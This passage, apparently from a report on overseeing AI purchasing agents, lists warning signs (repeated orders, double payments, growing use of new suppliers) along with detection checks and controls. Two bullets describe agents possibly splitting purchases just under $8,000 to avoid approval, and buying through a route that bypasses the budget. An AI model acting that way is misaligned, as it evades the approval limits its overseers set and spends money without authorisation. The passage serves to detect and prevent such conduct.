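- **Stock keeps growing although every order is within the limits.** In one run of *AutoVend* (2026), a simulation of vending machines, an agent placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. It already had 2,158 units of one of them and bought 80 more. A real café in Stockholm had a similar problem, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Its agent had a $21,000 budget and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, apparently because it forgot earlier orders. A smaller budget would limit this waste, but comparing each order with current stock would prevent more of it.
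- **The company pays for the same thing twice.** The agents are probably retrying failed payments as if they were new purchases. Giving each purchase its own number makes this easy to catch. A check of this kind flagged 410 of 411 accidental double payments in Srivastava and Paul's tests.
- **Many orders are just under $8,000, or one supplier gets several in a day.** The agents may be splitting larger purchases to avoid approval.
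- **New suppliers are getting a growing share of the orders.** For 17 of the 18 models that Fan and colleagues tested, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a purchasing system that would respond to a quarter of worrying deals with new suppliers by lowering the amount an agent can commit alone, or by requiring a person to review those suppliers.
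- **A supplier's monthly statement shows an order that the ledger does not.** The agents have a way to buy that bypasses the budget, and the company should halt them without waiting for the monthly review.
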